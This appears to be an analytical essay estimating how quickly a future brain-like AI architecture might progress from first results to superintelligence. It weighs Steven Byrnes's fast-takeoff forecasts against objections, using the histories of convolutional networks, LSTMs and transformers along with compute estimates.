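Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, goes much further than Alexander in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the next kind of AI to learn as the human brain does. He points out that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million copies of much the same small circuit, and that its design has to fit in the genome. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm nobody has found yet.

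He makes three estimates about it:

- Training it to human level would take a thousandth of the computing that went into the language models of 2022, on something like one gaming card.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
- That stretch would last between zero and two years.

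Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before the first impressive results. Language models learn their skills by imitating human text, so they become useful early but, in his view, are then limited by what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and he expects whatever gets it to human level to take it further. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

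Byrnes and Bouchard are therefore measuring different periods. Byrnes counts from when people notice the new design, and he thinks that shortly before then it will look like a niche subject with a few enthusiasts, as convolutional networks did in 2005. By his measure, the historical waits were short. All the leading ImageNet teams were using convolutional networks two years after AlexNet, and Google's translation service came two years after the 2014 papers.

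His figure for research effort is also less odd than it sounds. Three people worked on Google's translation system for about half a year, and then more than 30 worked on it for another half-year. That comes to roughly 17 person-years, not counting the chip designers.

But these projects ended with a better product, which is far from superhuman ability. On ImageNet's photographs, the best networks didn't match Karpathy's error rate of about 5% until 2015, three years after AlexNet, and 24 teams entered the 2013 contest alone. The networks therefore took longer than Byrnes's upper limit, and probably more than 30 person-years, to go from first being noticed to roughly human level on this far narrower task.

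The estimated computing, a thousandth of what GPT-4's training used, is 2 × 10²² FLOP, still 140 times what Google's translation network took. Ten H100s, each running about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do it in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes suggests. We can't tell from these cases whether that would be enough, because every system in them improved with more computing, and a big jump in ability with far less computing would be new.

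### The case for a slower course

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the main objections in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weak versions of any new design to come first, running on large clusters and perhaps combined with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger machine to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

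A simple idea can also take years to develop. Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but working out what belongs in it took many years. He adds that chess and Go programs took a long time to pass through the human range. Even for AlphaZero, he estimates that playing far better than the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computing as reaching a skilled player's level.

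This last objection is weaker than it looks when combined with Alexander's point. If a small design worked, its owners could rent a machine 300 times larger straight away, because the largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25,000 times Byrnes's figure. They would not have to wait the three and a half years that a 300-fold increase takes when training runs grow about fivefold a year, as they have been doing.

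Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of, say, 20 innovations, and researchers who had found a few would have a mediocre AGI with years of work ahead. Byrnes replied that a partial system would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was nearly finished. The LSTM's history supports the commenter. The 1997 version worked on artificial tasks, the forget gate made it work on continuous streams, and CTC let it train on transcripts without timing information. Each addition was useful by itself, and together they took nine years.

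### One big change or many small ones?

How quickly the next architecture matures depends partly on whether researchers usually get close to the best possible version of a method soon after they start on it, or need thousands of small improvements to get there. Byrnes (2026) takes up this question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* because he thinks it bears on his forecast.

He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the replacement of the LSTM explained most of the gains in efficiency up to 2023. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the remaining progress came from better data. For example, Karpathy's small language model nanochat matches GPT-2, a model of 2019, for a six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes's rough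 breakdown is:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

A brain-like system would not depend on human text, he argues, so it would have no long series of data improvements to go through.

Commenters objected that Gundlach's experiments covered only a few of the field's inventions. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models and said that one of them, the optimiser Muon, roughly doubles efficiency. A co-author replied that the study stops in 2023, so these techniques were outside its scope. Byrnes first put the gain at three to five times and raised it to ten after these comments, so the estimate is not very firm. Another commenter accepted the finding but drew the opposite conclusion. This commenter argued that if better algorithms can add only so much without more computing, AI systems that improve their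 own software will run out of gains, and progress will be slower until someone builds more chips.

Byrnes wrote that studies of ImageNet might give different results, though he hadn't checked, and they do. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2019, or about 70% a year, with no change as large as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Smaller components also accounted for up to 6 of the 8 points by which AlexNet beat the best older system. But Krizhevsky combined those components in about a year, so a long list of improvements needn't take thousands of people.

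### Which waits would come back

Data collection and software would probably delay a new architecture much less now. LeCun's group had to write its own programming tools, while a researcher today can download free ones. Text and pictures are plentiful, although an architecture that learned mainly by controlling robots might need recordings that nobody has made.

A future architecture would have to wait for suitable parallel hardware only if it ran poorly on current chips, as the LSTM does compared with the transformer. One of Byrnes's readers argued that brains move far more data for each calculation than GPUs can, which would be a reason to doubt that a brain-like design could run well on a gaming card. The reader also gave a figure of 5,000 GPUs to match one brain, but it came from a chatbot and was unchecked.

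The delay most likely to recur is the time it takes to find the design, which is also the hardest to estimate. CTC needed no new hardware, yet nobody published it until 2006. Today's candidates to replace the transformer are not obviously better than it. Another reader pointed out that several of them, including xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, match the transformer without clearly beating it.

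Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science, and he expects the search for new architectures to speed up again once AI systems can contribute to it. But in 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine.

Tuning a new architecture would take less time than it did for convolutional networks and LSTMs, because a laboratory can now run many experiments at once. But small experiments can mislead. Forethought points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that many past improvements helped more as training runs grew. Language model developers used a poor balance between network size and amount of training text until 2022, and Byrnes suggests that they missed the better balance partly because checking required many very large runs.

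A new architecture would have to compete with language models, an entrenched rival with far more money behind it than the support vector machines and old speech recognisers that held up neural networks for years. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Byrnes agrees that a new design will struggle for attention until it can do things that language models can't. That lack of attention would delay the design, but few people would notice its progress, so the extra time would give little warning.

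Others can still get computing power despite the rival's money. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI concludes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs. An outsider with a good early result could rent some of it, on a scale that was hardly possible for the Toronto students in 2012.

### What two successes can show

Two cases are very little evidence. If the next gap is drawn from the same distribution as these two, then by symmetry each of the three is equally likely to be the shortest, so there is a one-in-three chance that the next gap will be shorter than the LSTM's 19 years, with no lower limit. The two cases are also not really independent, because the same cheap graphics cards helped to end both waits.

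They are also famous partly because the waits were so long. Other ideas in the same history spread much faster.

| Idea | Published | Large-scale service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 2006 | Google voice search, 2015 | 9 |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Google Translate, 2016 | 1 |
| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |

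The table is also biased, so it is weak evidence that waits are getting shorter. An idea published in 2015 can appear in it only if it succeeded within eleven years. A 2015 design that will succeed in 2035 can't be listed yet. Waits for recent ideas therefore look shorter than they are, and the two long gaps make waits for older ideas look longer than they were.

This history leaves out architectures that failed. Deep belief networks had tens of millions of weights on graphics cards by 2009, more than most convolutional networks of the time, and researchers later largely abandoned them. Counting such failures would lower the odds that any particular new design matters, but it would not lengthen the wait for one that does. The argument that there will be decades of warning depends on that wait being long.

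That argument also depends on people recognizing an important architecture when it is published. In 1997, nothing indicated that Google would one day use the LSTM for translation. The next important architecture may already exist in a paper that few people have read. If it appeared in 2015, even a 20-year gap would end in 2035.
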